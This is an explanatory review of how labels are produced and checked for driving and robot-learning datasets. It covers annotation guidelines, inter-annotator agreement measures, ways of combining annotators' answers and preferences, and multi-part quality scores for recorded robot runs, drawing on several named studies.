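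Public datasets have the same problem. Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, show that Cityscapes labels a cyclist and the bicycle separately, while Waymo's dataset and nuImages label them as one object but assign it different classes. A police motorcycle is a "police vehicle" in nuImages and a motorcycle in Cityscapes. The researchers built a method that translates labels from several datasets into the conventions of one. Detectors trained on the translated labels scored up to 4.8 points higher in average precision, a 100-point measure of how well they find and classify objects, than detectors whose extra labels were generated in other ways. But that gain reflects the whole method, including improvements that have little to do with conflicting labeling rules.

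Limited resources affect all of this. A quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that manual checks had dropped from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A half-hidden pedestrian at night takes time to find and is easy to miss under a deadline. Other participants said that annotators skip edge cases to meet quotas, that low pay keeps out people who know the subject, and that high turnover means constantly training new staff. A data scientist estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly at the start. That figure comes from one person's experience, and the study did not compare labels from better and worse paid teams.

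### Short instructions or complete ones

The usual remedy for an unclear case is another rule, which makes the instructions longer. One participant called it contradictory to want concise guidelines that also cover every detail. A perception expert at the annotation company argued that "annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines". Heyn and colleagues give 20 seconds per image as an example of a time limit, and an annotator working that fast has no time to look up a rule in a long document. Yet others blamed vague guidelines for the errors they saw.

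An experiment outside the car industry tested this directly. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 annotators to outline medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Of these, 156 annotators worked for four professional companies and 708 were on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their instructions were a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and uncommon cases, or the longer text with pictures.

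The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors for all five providers, by 14 to 52 per cent compared with the longer text. A severe error was an outline that did not overlap the instrument at all. Most of the improvement came on difficult images. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures did not make their outlines significantly more accurate.

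The same study surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work and expected both longer descriptions and pictures to help. Pictures did help, but longer descriptions did not. This is a good reason to trust practitioners about where problems start, but to test their proposed solutions before adopting them.

Professional annotators' odds of making a severe error were also about a tenth of those of the Mechanical Turk workers. But the two groups differed in how many hours they worked, how they were recruited and how much of their income came from labelling, so the comparison can't show how much pay or training contributed.

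A follow-up, *Quality Assured* (2024), compared better instructions with annotation companies' own quality checks. Good instructions with pictures improved the labels much more than an extra round of checking did, possibly because the checkers work from the same poor instructions as the annotators.

Pictures can therefore partly resolve the conflict, because they can cover more cases without making annotators read more. How well this works for driving depends on the rule. A picture can easily show where a box should end behind a bumper. It would be harder to show which pedestrians are "relevant", because that may depend on where the car is going. One of Saeeda and colleagues' participants had found that annotators interpreted "relevant" in different ways.

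### How an error reaches the car

The companion study began with 64 kinds of problem from the interviews. The researchers dropped those that came up three times or fewer and kept 18:

| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors from bias, including too much trust in automatic labels |
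| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators not knowing the purpose; faulty hand-offs; too little review and logging; no shared standards; labels that don't match across sensors |

Many of these entries describe possible causes of labeling errors, such as a faulty hand-off, rather than errors a checker can find in the data, such as a wrong class. Some also overlap, as "insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" do. The list is useful for looking for causes but awkward for counting errors, since one bad box could fall under four headings. Because the researchers selected problems by how often people mentioned them, they could also have left out a rare error with severe consequences.

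Four practitioners reviewed the list using a questionnaire. A safety expert at a carmaker compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that engineers already use, and another reviewer wanted it to include the probability and severity of each error. Their responses show that the categories made sense to practitioners, but four reviewers are too few to establish that the list is complete.

Together, the interviews suggest how an error could develop, although nobody followed a single case from start to finish. A carmaker might ask its supplier for a system that never misses a pedestrian, and the supplier might then ask an annotation company to label all relevant pedestrians. One participant recalled uncertainty over whether a person on a scooter was relevant. The carmaker might have answered at once, but the same participant said that carmakers' requirements may not reach suppliers directly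 and can be incomplete or altered by the time annotators see them.

Some annotators now box scooter riders and others don't. Suppose 60 per cent of riders get a box and nothing in the images explains which ones. A detector that outputs probabilities minimizes its average training error by giving every rider about 0.6. If the engineers ignore detections below 0.7 to avoid braking for shadows, the car ignores all of these riders, even though annotators boxed most of them.

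Testing may not expose the problem. If annotators labelled the test images under the same unclear rule, 40 per cent of the riders in those images also have no box. Missing them does not lower the detector's score, and if a better detector found them, they would count as false alarms.

Telling annotators what the labels were for could have stopped this early. A machine-learning expert said annotators had reported that they would do better work if they knew what the labels were meant to train. The purpose can also determine which mistakes to avoid. Another participant wanted annotators to avoid "optimistic" boxes because underestimating an object's size causes trouble in collision avoidance. An annotator who knows only that boxes should be tight has no reason to prefer a slightly large box to a slightly small one.

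### Standards and law

Saeeda and colleagues found that companies use ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, and the car-safety standard ISO 26262, along with their own rules. They describe ISO/IEC 5259 as requiring clear and consistent data, and present their recommendations as a way to meet such requirements in daily work. A requirement for consistency is too general to settle specific questions, such as whether to draw a box around a scooter rider. Despite the standards, participants in the companion study complained that every company follows its own guideline and that no common benchmark lets a buyer compare annotation providers.

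The EU's AI Act came up in the interviews because of its data governance rules in Article 10, which explicitly cover annotation and labelling. But the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 10 directly to cars covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. It requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. A carmaker may still choose to follow Article 10, as some participants seem to recommend.

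### A written agreement before labelling starts

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents to prevent these errors. The carmaker, supplier and annotation company first fill in a negotiation card for each dataset. The worked example is an emergency braking system for cities, where the annotators have to distinguish pedestrians from riders:

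| Field on the card | What the example says |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Brake for people in dense traffic; missing anyone within 50 metres is a safety failure |
| Context and representation | At least 15% e-scooter riders, 10% wheelchair users and 5% children; at least 5% of road users heavily hidden |
| Ethics and law | Blur faces and number plates before annotators see the images |
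| Tools, classes and hand-off | A pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a scooter; a rider is anyone on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard |
| Quality checks and feedback | Find more than 99% of road users or lose the batch; audit 10% every week; flag unclear frames and discuss them in a weekly call |
| Ownership and versions | The head of the data team approves every change; each batch records which version of the rules it followed |

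Annotators can use this card to answer the question about the scooter. It also classifies a construction worker on foot as a pedestrian, but has no field for a wave or for the authority to direct traffic. Leaving these out is reasonable for emergency braking. If another team later wanted to use the labels for a car that has to follow a worker's gestures, they could see from the stated objective that the dataset was made for something else.

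The second document turns the agreement into separate rules. Each rule specifies what the annotator must do when a certain thing appears in a certain context, with any necessary constraint. It also has an identifier, a type (standard, edge case or exception), a link to the card, a reason, a test and a picture. For example, when the lower half of a pedestrian in a city is hidden, the annotator must draw the box around the full estimated body, including where the feet would touch the ground. The stated reason is that the software needs this contact point to predict the person's path.

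That settles what to do with the hidden legs, but the test is harder to write. The template's general example is an overlap of at least 0.95 with a reference box, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the person is 1.8 metres tall and the boxes differ only at the feet, the annotator has to guess where the hidden feet are to within about 9 centimetres. Someone also has to produce the reference box, perhaps from an earlier frame in which the feet were visible, so even with a precise rule, checking the annotator's box can involve guesswork.

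Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by filling in the emergency braking example, which they based on a published safety case, and by comparing the documents with the 18 error types. They judged that DARS addresses at least one root cause of every type. The card covers 29 of the 44 causes and the separate rules cover 18, which suggests to them that many errors start before labeling begins.

No annotators used DARS in this evaluation, so the numbers count the problems it was designed to address, not the errors it prevented. The designers made the comparison themselves, and Saeeda worked on both DARS and the list of errors. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, plan trials in industry, and concede that no document stops annotators from getting tired. A fair trial would have to include pictures in the ordinary instructions too, because Rädsch and colleagues' results suggest that pictures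 alone could account for much of any improvement.

### Measuring what a rule changes

The interviews show where experienced people believe errors begin. They can't show how many labels an unclear rule makes wrong, or how much worse it makes a model, because no participant labelled the same images under two sets of instructions.

The driving experiments come close to answering this question. In a student thesis, *The influence of data annotation process requirements on performance criteria*, Mohammedali and Adam (2023) compared models using datasets annotated under different requirements and concluded that the requirements substantially influenced precision and recall. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured annotation errors in a few recorded sequences, then added random errors of similar size to the test labels of Argoverse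 2, a public driving dataset. A detector's scores dropped by more than the margin by which it had once led the benchmark. Because the detector itself had not changed, the result is better evidence of how far to trust small differences on a leaderboard than of how a car would drive.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel existing datasets, with instructions to include uncertain and partly visible objects. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of the increase reflects a different rule rather than careless work, because KITTI's original labels treated some regions as "don't care" areas. By the new standard, 22,710 objects were missing from the original labels, but only 961 of them were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class the new annotators largely agreed on. Most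 of the missing objects were therefore small or doubtful, and instructions about what to include matter most for such objects. The number of objects in Cityscapes, where the original labels were more complete, rose by only 5 per cent. Detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

Penquitt and colleagues also found misplaced boxes for 18 per cent of KITTI's original objects and wrong classes for under 3 per cent. In Cityscapes the figures were about 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. This casts some doubt on the view of Heyn and colleagues' participants that inconsistent classes are a bigger problem than imprecise boxes. The participants may still be right about their own data, since companies often use many more classes than the seven or eight in this comparison, and labelling a pedestrian as a traffic cone could do more harm than many imprecise boxes.

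## How often annotators agree, and how their answers are combined

When two annotators label the same scene differently, one of them may have made a mistake, the labeling rule may be unclear, or they may want different things from the car. Developers usually start by giving several people the same items and counting how often their answers match. Annotators can agree on most items and still disagree often about the cases that matter most.

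### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators watch recordings of 100 emergency-braking events and decide whether the car was justified in braking. They agree on 90 events, and each calls 90 justified. Two people who handed out 90 "justified" verdicts at random, without watching anything, would also agree most of the time. Both would say "justified" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of events and "unjustified" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, which adds up to 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

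$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had called only 50 events justified, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.8.

Breaking down the matches explains the lower number. With these totals, both annotators said "justified" on 85 events and "unjustified" on 5. They disagreed on the other 10, with each annotator saying "unjustified" on 5. So at least one of them suspected needless braking in 15 events, and they agreed on only a third of those. An engineer looking for needless braking would care much more about those 15 events than the other 85.

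Kappa in this form handles two annotators and counts every mismatch as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, copes with missing answers, and can take the size of a disagreement into account, so that "somewhat agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from shuffling all the answers at random:

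$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score means systematic disagreement. By a common convention, scores above 0.80 are strong and those from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable.

### Three engineers and 204 brake activations

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) studied real judgements of this kind. They ran a simple automatic emergency braking system on drone recordings of traffic and found 358 activations, or moments when it would have braked. They removed 108 because a vehicle left the recording too early. Three people with a background in automotive engineering answered questions about each of the other 250 on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and flagged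 possible data errors. Betschinske and Peters then left out 46 activations with possible errors and analysed the answers for the remaining 204.

| Question | Alpha | Same answer from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Is the situation critical? | 0.711 | 69.1% |
| Would there have been a collision without braking? | 0.655 | 72.1% |
| As the driver, would you want the system to step in? | 0.642 | 70.6% |
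| Overall, was the activation correct? | 0.697 | 73.0% |
| Do you agree with an automatic rule's verdict? | 0.120 | 76.0% |

The first four alphas are close to the lower limit of the acceptable range, and two of them fall just below it. The last question has the most identical answers but by far the lowest alpha, 0.12. The labellers answered it after seeing the rule's verdict, and they nearly always chose "strongly agree". The published breakdown implies that whenever all three gave the same answer, it was this one. With so little variation, chance agreement is very high, so a few dissenting answers can pull alpha down. A developer needs both columns to see that the low alpha doesn't mean the labellers disagreed about most events.

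Some of the disagreement came from how people used the scale. When judging whether the activation was correct, one labeller gave a neutral or "somewhat" answer 32 times, while the other two did so 3 and 11 times.

A deeper problem was that "justified" can mean different things. Betschinske and Peters found three definitions in earlier work. Braking can be justified because the driver would want it, because the situation is dangerous by some measure, or because a collision would otherwise happen. Their rule uses the last definition, and counts an activation as correct if the car would have hit something had the driver kept the same acceleration along the recorded path. Only 36 of the 204 activations met this test, and in 21 of those 36, at least one labeller was neutral about the verdict or disagreed with it. In 18 of those 21, the car was still accelerating or only braking lightly, and a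 tiny change in speed would have prevented the collision. A labeller who imagines an inattentive driver could call the braking necessary, while one who expects the driver to ease off the accelerator could call it premature.

The labellers also had no view from the driver's seat. They watched boxes moving on a top-down replay and could also check plots of each road user's movement. Betschinske and Peters think this limited view probably caused some of the disagreement, which is plausible because a box doesn't show whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. But nobody repeated the task with camera footage, so the study doesn't measure how much the replays contributed.

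Labellers can all agree and still be wrong. The three labellers were told to flag any recording in which two vehicles' boxes overlapped, since this suggested a data error. Each caught between 50 and 97 per cent of the 38 events with overlaps, and all three missed the same one.

### Facts and judgements

*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often annotators agreed on a factual question and on two that required more judgement. Two experienced drivers separately labelled the same 200 dashcam images, using the same manual. They disagreed on 4 images about whether a stop sign faced the car (a kappa of 0.927), on 37 about how dense the traffic was (0.688), and on 87 about how good the visibility was at the intersection (0.325).

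The manual's instruction for the stop sign was to look for a red triangular sign turned towards the car. To choose one of the three visibility levels, the drivers had to imagine what might come out from behind a wall or a hedge. This is harder with a still image, because a moving driver sees around the hedge a moment later. Both drivers had a fairly cautious style, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

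This matters when developers use such labels to test a model. With detailed examples in its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the drivers' visibility labels 57.0 per cent of the time, and the drivers matched each other 56.5 per cent of the time. The model might judge visibility about as well as a person, or the labels might be too inconsistent to reveal its mistakes. Developers can't tell which from the score, and labelling more images in the same way wouldn't help much.

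### What people want from robots

For *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to watch pairs of videos of robots attempting the same task and choose the better attempt. All three chose the same video in 78.5 per cent of 200 pairs from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and in 80.0 per cent of 200 pairs from a simulator built to match a real robot.

These figures also need correcting for chance, because three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25 per cent of the time. When three annotators split, two of them still agree, so the average agreement between any two was about 86 per cent on the LIBERO pairs. Because the order of the videos was random, two annotators would agree by chance about 50 per cent of the time. Corrected for this, agreement is roughly 0.71 for LIBERO and 0.73 for the other simulator, similar to the best result in the braking study.

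In a third of the pairs, one attempt succeeded and the other failed, which should have made them easy to judge. If the annotators were unanimous on all 67 of those, they were unanimous on only 68 to 70 per cent of the pairs where both attempts succeeded or both failed. Their instructions listed smoothness, continuity, completing the task and control of force, but didn't rank them. Two annotators could follow these instructions and still prefer different videos because one cared more about smoothness.

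People agree less about how a robot should behave around them. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 people written scenarios about a companion robot at home. If the user is upset but busy working, for example, the robot could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Each scenario usually had about ten possible actions, and on average the most popular one was the first choice of 51.5 per cent of respondents.

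First choices can understate how much people agree, however. In one scenario, the robot's battery was low and it had a task coming up in about 25 minutes. Most people wanted it to go and charge. Only one chose quiet companionship, but 12 of the 17 respondents marked it as appropriate. A developer who recorded only first choices might wrongly conclude that people objected to quiet companionship.

The questionnaire also repeated one scenario for each person. Of the 99 people with usable answers, 43 made the same first choice again and 56 changed it. Xu and colleagues point out that a single repeat can't distinguish inattention from a changing preference. Still, because many people changed their own choice, a difference between two people's answers may not reflect a lasting difference in what they want.

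Repeating more questions can help distinguish unusual preferences from inconsistent answers. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which of five actions they would prefer in each of 1,800 scenarios, and repeated 20 of the scenarios without telling them. Someone who differs from everyone else but gives the same answers twice probably has an unusual preference. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of decisions that stayed the same, and gave more consistent people more weight when averaging a model's scores across participants.

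This weight is too high for careless participants because it isn't corrected for chance. People selected 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who picked about that many at random would repeat roughly half of their decisions by luck, and so get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal when someone misunderstands it the same way both times. The disagreement among these ten people is weak evidence of how much the public disagrees, because the researchers picked them from a group of 20 for having the most different questionnaire answers.

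### Majority votes and reliability weights

Training usually needs one answer per item, and the simplest way to get one is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if a scene is so misleading that each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

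A majority vote also ignores the fact that some annotators are better than others. Suppose Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time. Anna says a brake activation was justified, and the other two say it wasn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the three make mistakes independently, then

$$P(\text{justified}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.8$$

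Anna is probably right, although she lost the vote. The probability that she is right also depends on how often activations are justified. If only one in five is, close to the share that met the rule in the braking study, the probability drops to exactly 0.5.

Developers rarely have an answer key to check that Anna is right 90 per cent of the time. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy from the answers alone. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

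It may seem odd that this can work without the right answers, but the pattern of agreement contains the information. In this example, Anna agrees with Ben 58 per cent of the time and with Carl 58 per cent of the time, while Ben and Carl agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. Let $a = 2p - 1$ measure how far an annotator with accuracy $p$ is above guessing. If mistakes are independent and equally likely for either answer, two annotators agree at a rate of $(1 + a_1 a_2)/2$. The three agreement rates then give products of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so

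$$a_{\text{Anna}}^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

This makes $a$ equal to 0.8 and Anna's accuracy 90 per cent, as long as most annotators do better than guessing. But the estimate needs a lot of data. With 200 shared events, a true agreement rate of 52 per cent could easily be measured as anything from 45 to 59 per cent, which is far too imprecise to identify Anna as the expert.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applies a related method to preference labels, also estimating annotators' reliability without knowing the right answers. Its combined labels were more accurate than a majority vote in nearly all comparisons, across different tasks and crowd sizes. Reward models trained on the combined labels also outperformed those trained on any one person's labels. A drawback is that everyone in the crowd has to answer every question.

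Reliability weights work well for correcting mistakes but can do harm when annotators want different things. Suppose ten annotators compare clips of a car overtaking cyclists. Seven prefer the car that leaves more room, and three prefer the car that loses less time. The three watch carefully and answer consistently, but they disagree with the majority on most pairs, so the method rates them as unreliable. If their estimated accuracy falls below 50 per cent, the method counts their choice of one clip as evidence for the other. A majority vote would also overrule them, but it wouldn't rate them as unreliable.

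Comparing each person with their own earlier answers, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this particular problem.

### Ties

Sometimes annotators split because the developers made them choose. Wang and colleagues allowed no ties, and three annotators who see no difference between two videos will split three times out of four. Letting annotators answer "about equal" turns this false disagreement into useful data. In the standard model of choice, developers can treat a tie as half a vote for each segment:

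$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A)$$

This loss is smallest when the two segments have equal total reward, which is the right result if they really are equally good.

If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, averaging their votes gives a half-and-half target, which wrongly trains the reward model as if everyone were indifferent between the two. Developers can avoid this by letting each annotator report a tie and by not treating a split vote as a tie. A tie option helps less with mistakes, because an annotator who overlooked a cyclist will probably still choose confidently, and a tired one may press "about equal" to get through the batch.

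### Dropping the unclear cases

Another approach is to remove items without a clear answer. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *DriveJudge* with data from DriveCritic, an earlier project that collected preferences between pairs of driving trajectories. GPT-4 had labelled the pairs, and people had checked the labels. In many pairs, both trajectories were safe and differed only slightly, for example because the car crept forward in one and stayed still in the other. Removing these pairs by hand cut the validation set from 1,166 to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597.

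There is a good argument for leaving out pairs in which neither trajectory is better, because a forced label on them is close to random and teaches a model nothing useful. Random labels also narrow the measured gap between models. On the reduced validation set, DriveJudge, which selects the driving rules that apply in a scene before scoring it, chose the preferred trajectory 82.8 per cent of the time, against 76.3 per cent for DriveCritic's own model. If both had scored 50 per cent on the missing pairs, their results on the full set would have been about 74 and 69 per cent.

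But the higher scores then apply only to driving decisions that people find clear. Creeping forward is harmless on an empty road, but annotators marked one car in DriveJudge's dataset as unreasonable because it crept too close to pedestrians while turning. At the roadworks, the choice is between creeping and waiting, and the right one depends on whether the worker is waving. Sun and colleagues kept pairs with a clear difference in safety, so they may well have kept cases like these. A team that dropped every pair with a split vote could lose them.

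If developers dropped every activation in the braking study for which at least one labeller was neutral about the rule's verdict or disagreed with it, they would lose 21 of the 36 activations in which the rule predicted a collision, but fewer than one in ten of the others. Predicted collisions would fall from about 18 to 9 per cent of the data. In all the other dropped cases, the car passed close to a pedestrian, a cyclist or another road user. Developers need these borderline cases to decide when a car should brake, and a system tested without them would look more dependable than it is.

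Dropping cases where annotators disagree also treats mistakes and differences in judgment alike. If one annotator missed a cyclist, a second look would have fixed the label and kept the scene. If the annotators disagree about how much room a cyclist needs, developers can learn from the scene that they have a decision to make. Removing recordings with broken data, as Betschinske and Peters did, is easier to defend because discussion would not recover what happened.

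A safer option is to keep the disputed cases, store every individual answer, and report test results for clear and disputed cases separately. Written reasons also help distinguish mistakes from differences in standards. The annotators of DriveJudge's own dataset briefly explained each verdict. If one person writes "no cyclist nearby" and another writes "too close to the cyclist", the first probably missed the cyclist. If both mention the cyclist and one adds that the gap is big enough, they disagree about how big the gap should be.

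### Modelling groups and individuals

The remaining approach is to model how people's preferences differ instead of looking for one answer. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that standard training treats conflicting values as noise, because it fits a single reward model to everybody's choices. Their method learns the main ways people's preferences vary, then adapts to each new user.

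The method first summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the numbers for the rejected trajectory from those for the chosen one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these differences vary most. In a kitchen, one direction might separate people who want the robot to open the microwave from people who want it to move the kettle. After a new user answers some comparisons, the directions that best predict those answers get the most weight in that user's reward function.

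Kalra and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each cared about a single objective. They tested two versions of the method, one with information about which answers came from the same annotator and one without it.

| Simulated kitchen | Single reward model | New method, annotators unknown | New method, annotators known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible tasks: choices predicted | 50% | 90% | 100% |
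| Two possible tasks: robot succeeded | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| Four possible tasks: choices predicted | 55% | 72% | 78% |
| Four possible tasks: robot succeeded | 0% | 5% | 66% |

With two conflicting groups, the single reward model predicted choices no better than chance. The new method predicted them much better, even without knowing who had answered what. But predicting a user's choices didn't reliably lead to a robot that did what the user wanted. Without annotator identities, success rates stayed low, and with four tasks the robot almost always failed. Identities alone weren't enough, since an older method that also used them succeeded only 36 per cent of the time with two tasks and 10 per cent with four.

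Developers who may want to study disagreement later should record which answers came from the same person. They can do this without names, as Xu and colleagues do with pseudonymous identifiers. Dawid and Skene's method needs the same record, because nobody can estimate an annotator's reliability without knowing which answers that annotator gave.

Modelling individuals can mistake errors for preferences, which is the opposite weakness to reliability weights. Someone who often fails to notice cyclists can look like someone who doesn't mind passing close to them, and a personalised reward model would then copy the mistake. Real people also rarely care about only one thing, so the groups would be harder to separate than in these simulations. *Crowd-PrefRL* offers a more modest use of the same idea, because it can detect a minority group without knowing in advance that one exists. Developers could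 then ask its members why they answer differently.

Developers who detect a group still have to decide what to do about it. In Kalra and colleagues' highway task, one simulated user cares about speed, another about staying in the right-hand lane, and a third about avoiding collisions. Adapting the car perfectly to the first user would count as a success in the experiment but would be unacceptable on a real road. A carmaker can let owners choose how quickly the car accelerates from a traffic light. But the room it leaves when passing a cyclist also affects the cyclist, so someone has to set a minimum regardless of the owner's preference.

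## What success labels and quality scores record about the same robot run

Even when annotators agree completely, their labels may contain very little information, because each label records only the answer to the question developers chose to ask. Applying several kinds of label to the same run is the most direct way to see what each kind leaves out. Several research teams have done this for robot arms that pick up, move and open things.

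### A preference next to a progress score

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general-purpose robot policies at seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. The annotators, called evaluators, also run the robot. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and asks a central server for two policies, which the server picks at random and does not identify. The evaluator runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the other.

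The evaluator then gives each policy a score from 0 to 100 based on the furthest point it reached, chooses the better policy, and explains the choice in writing. Atreya and colleagues let the evaluators decide what "better" meant.

In 11 per cent of the comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one policy despite equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score. In one case of equal scores, both policies picked up a cup they should have pushed, then put it down on the table. The evaluator preferred the policy that then returned to its starting position, because the other one kept going back to grab the cup. The instruction presumably didn't mention stopping, and a score for the furthest point reached can't go down afterwards.

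Average progress scores still ranked the seven policies well. This is weaker evidence for progress scores than it seems, because the reference ranking also averaged progress scores, from 4,284 runs. Preferences can separate two runs with the same score, but the preferred run may also have failed.

### What a successful run can contain

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of labels to 2,301 recorded runs of real robots from 23 sources. The sources had defined success differently. One put runs in which the robot recovered from a mistake in the same group as failures. RoboArena's evaluators could count a goal as reached even if the robot later undid it. RoboGrade generally requires the goal to hold at the end of the video, with exceptions for momentary goals such as pressing a button.

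| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the robot did what the instruction asked |
| Progress | The share of milestones reached on a checklist, such as lifting an object or leaving it in its place |
| Harm | Drops, collisions, spills, damage and contact with a person; minor if the effects don't last, severe if there is damage, a large spill, an object out of reach, a stuck robot or contact with a person |
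| Retries | How often the robot made a new attempt at a step it had already tried |
| Recoverability | After a failure, whether the robot could still finish without help |

The robot completed the task in 58 per cent of the runs. Of the successful runs, 38.9 per cent contained a harmful event, a retry or both. Of the failed runs, 61.2 per cent reached at least one milestone, and 90.7 per cent ended in a state from which the robot could still have finished. These percentages describe the collection, not robots in general, because some of the sources gathered failures on purpose or staged them.

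### From labels to a score

Navasardyan and colleagues combine the labels into a score from 0 to 5:

$$s = B - H - R - u$$

The base $B$ is 5 for a completed task and $4p$ for an incomplete one, where $p$ is the share of milestones reached. The harm penalty $H$ is 0.5 if the worst event was minor and 2 if it was severe. The retry penalty $R$ is 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for three or more. The last term, $u$, is 1 if the robot failed and could not have recovered. A negative result becomes 0, and a run that reached any milestone gets at least 1.

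In one of the paper's examples, a robot must pick up and place three rings, which makes six milestones. The table compares the paper's three versions of this task with a hypothetical clean run.

| Run | Success label | Milestones | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places all three rings cleanly | Success | 6 of 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Drops the third ring on the table, picks it up again and places it | Success | 6 of 6 | 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 4 |
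| Drops the third ring within reach and does not place it | Failure | 5 of 6 | 4 × 5/6 − 0.5 | 2.83 |
| Drops the third ring off the table | Failure | 5 of 6 | 4 × 5/6 − 2 − 1 = 0.33, raised to the minimum | 1 |

The first two runs have the same success label and reach the same number of milestones, as do the last two, but all four runs have different quality scores.

But the score also depends on how bad its designers think each event is. They set the penalties by asking people for feedback on a sample of runs. A robot that completes its task but hits a person gets 5 − 2 = 3. In another of their examples, a robot puts a remote control in a drawer but leaves the drawer open, reaching three of four milestones. It also gets 3, though few people would call the two runs equally good. Since only the worst event counts, five small collisions lower the score no more than one does.

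Navasardyan and colleagues say that safety-critical uses may need different penalties. Separate labels are more valuable than any particular score because developers who keep them can change the penalties without relabelling anything.

### Where people and the score disagree

Two people who had not helped to set the penalties each compared 200 pairs of runs, seeing only the instruction and the videos. Their preferences matched the score 80 per cent of the time on average, and matched each other 88 per cent of the time. (Neither figure is corrected for chance.)

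The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that people had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or harmful event. In those cases the score may be the better record. People also cared about speed, but the score captures a difference in speed only when it results from retries. Because the 80 per cent figure reflects both people's oversights and the score's omissions, the other 20 per cent is not the score's error rate.

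People may also notice an event without minding it. Navasardyan and colleagues compared their score with the judgements of RoboArena's evaluators. Where evaluators had called two successful runs equally good, the score agreed only 35 per cent of the time, while progress alone agreed 83 per cent. Most of the disagreements involved retries and minor harm. Where evaluators preferred one of two successful runs with equal progress, including the penalties raised agreement from 20 to 70 per cent. The penalties therefore help explain people's preferences, but also separate runs that people consider equal.

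The score agreed with the evaluator's preference less often when both robots failed, matching it only 45 per cent of the time. Evaluators sometimes gave credit for reaching towards the right object, which comes before the first milestone on the checklist.

### Choosing demonstrations by score

If harm and retries matter, a policy should learn better from demonstrations that contain fewer of them. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 1,926 runs in which a robot puts an object in a basket. In some runs, they provoked mistakes by pushing the arm or opening the gripper too early. They trained policies to imitate runs chosen at random, successful runs only, or the runs with the highest scores, and tested each policy on 200 new scenes.

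| Training data (time steps) | Harmful runs: random choice | Harmful runs: successes only | Harmful runs: highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

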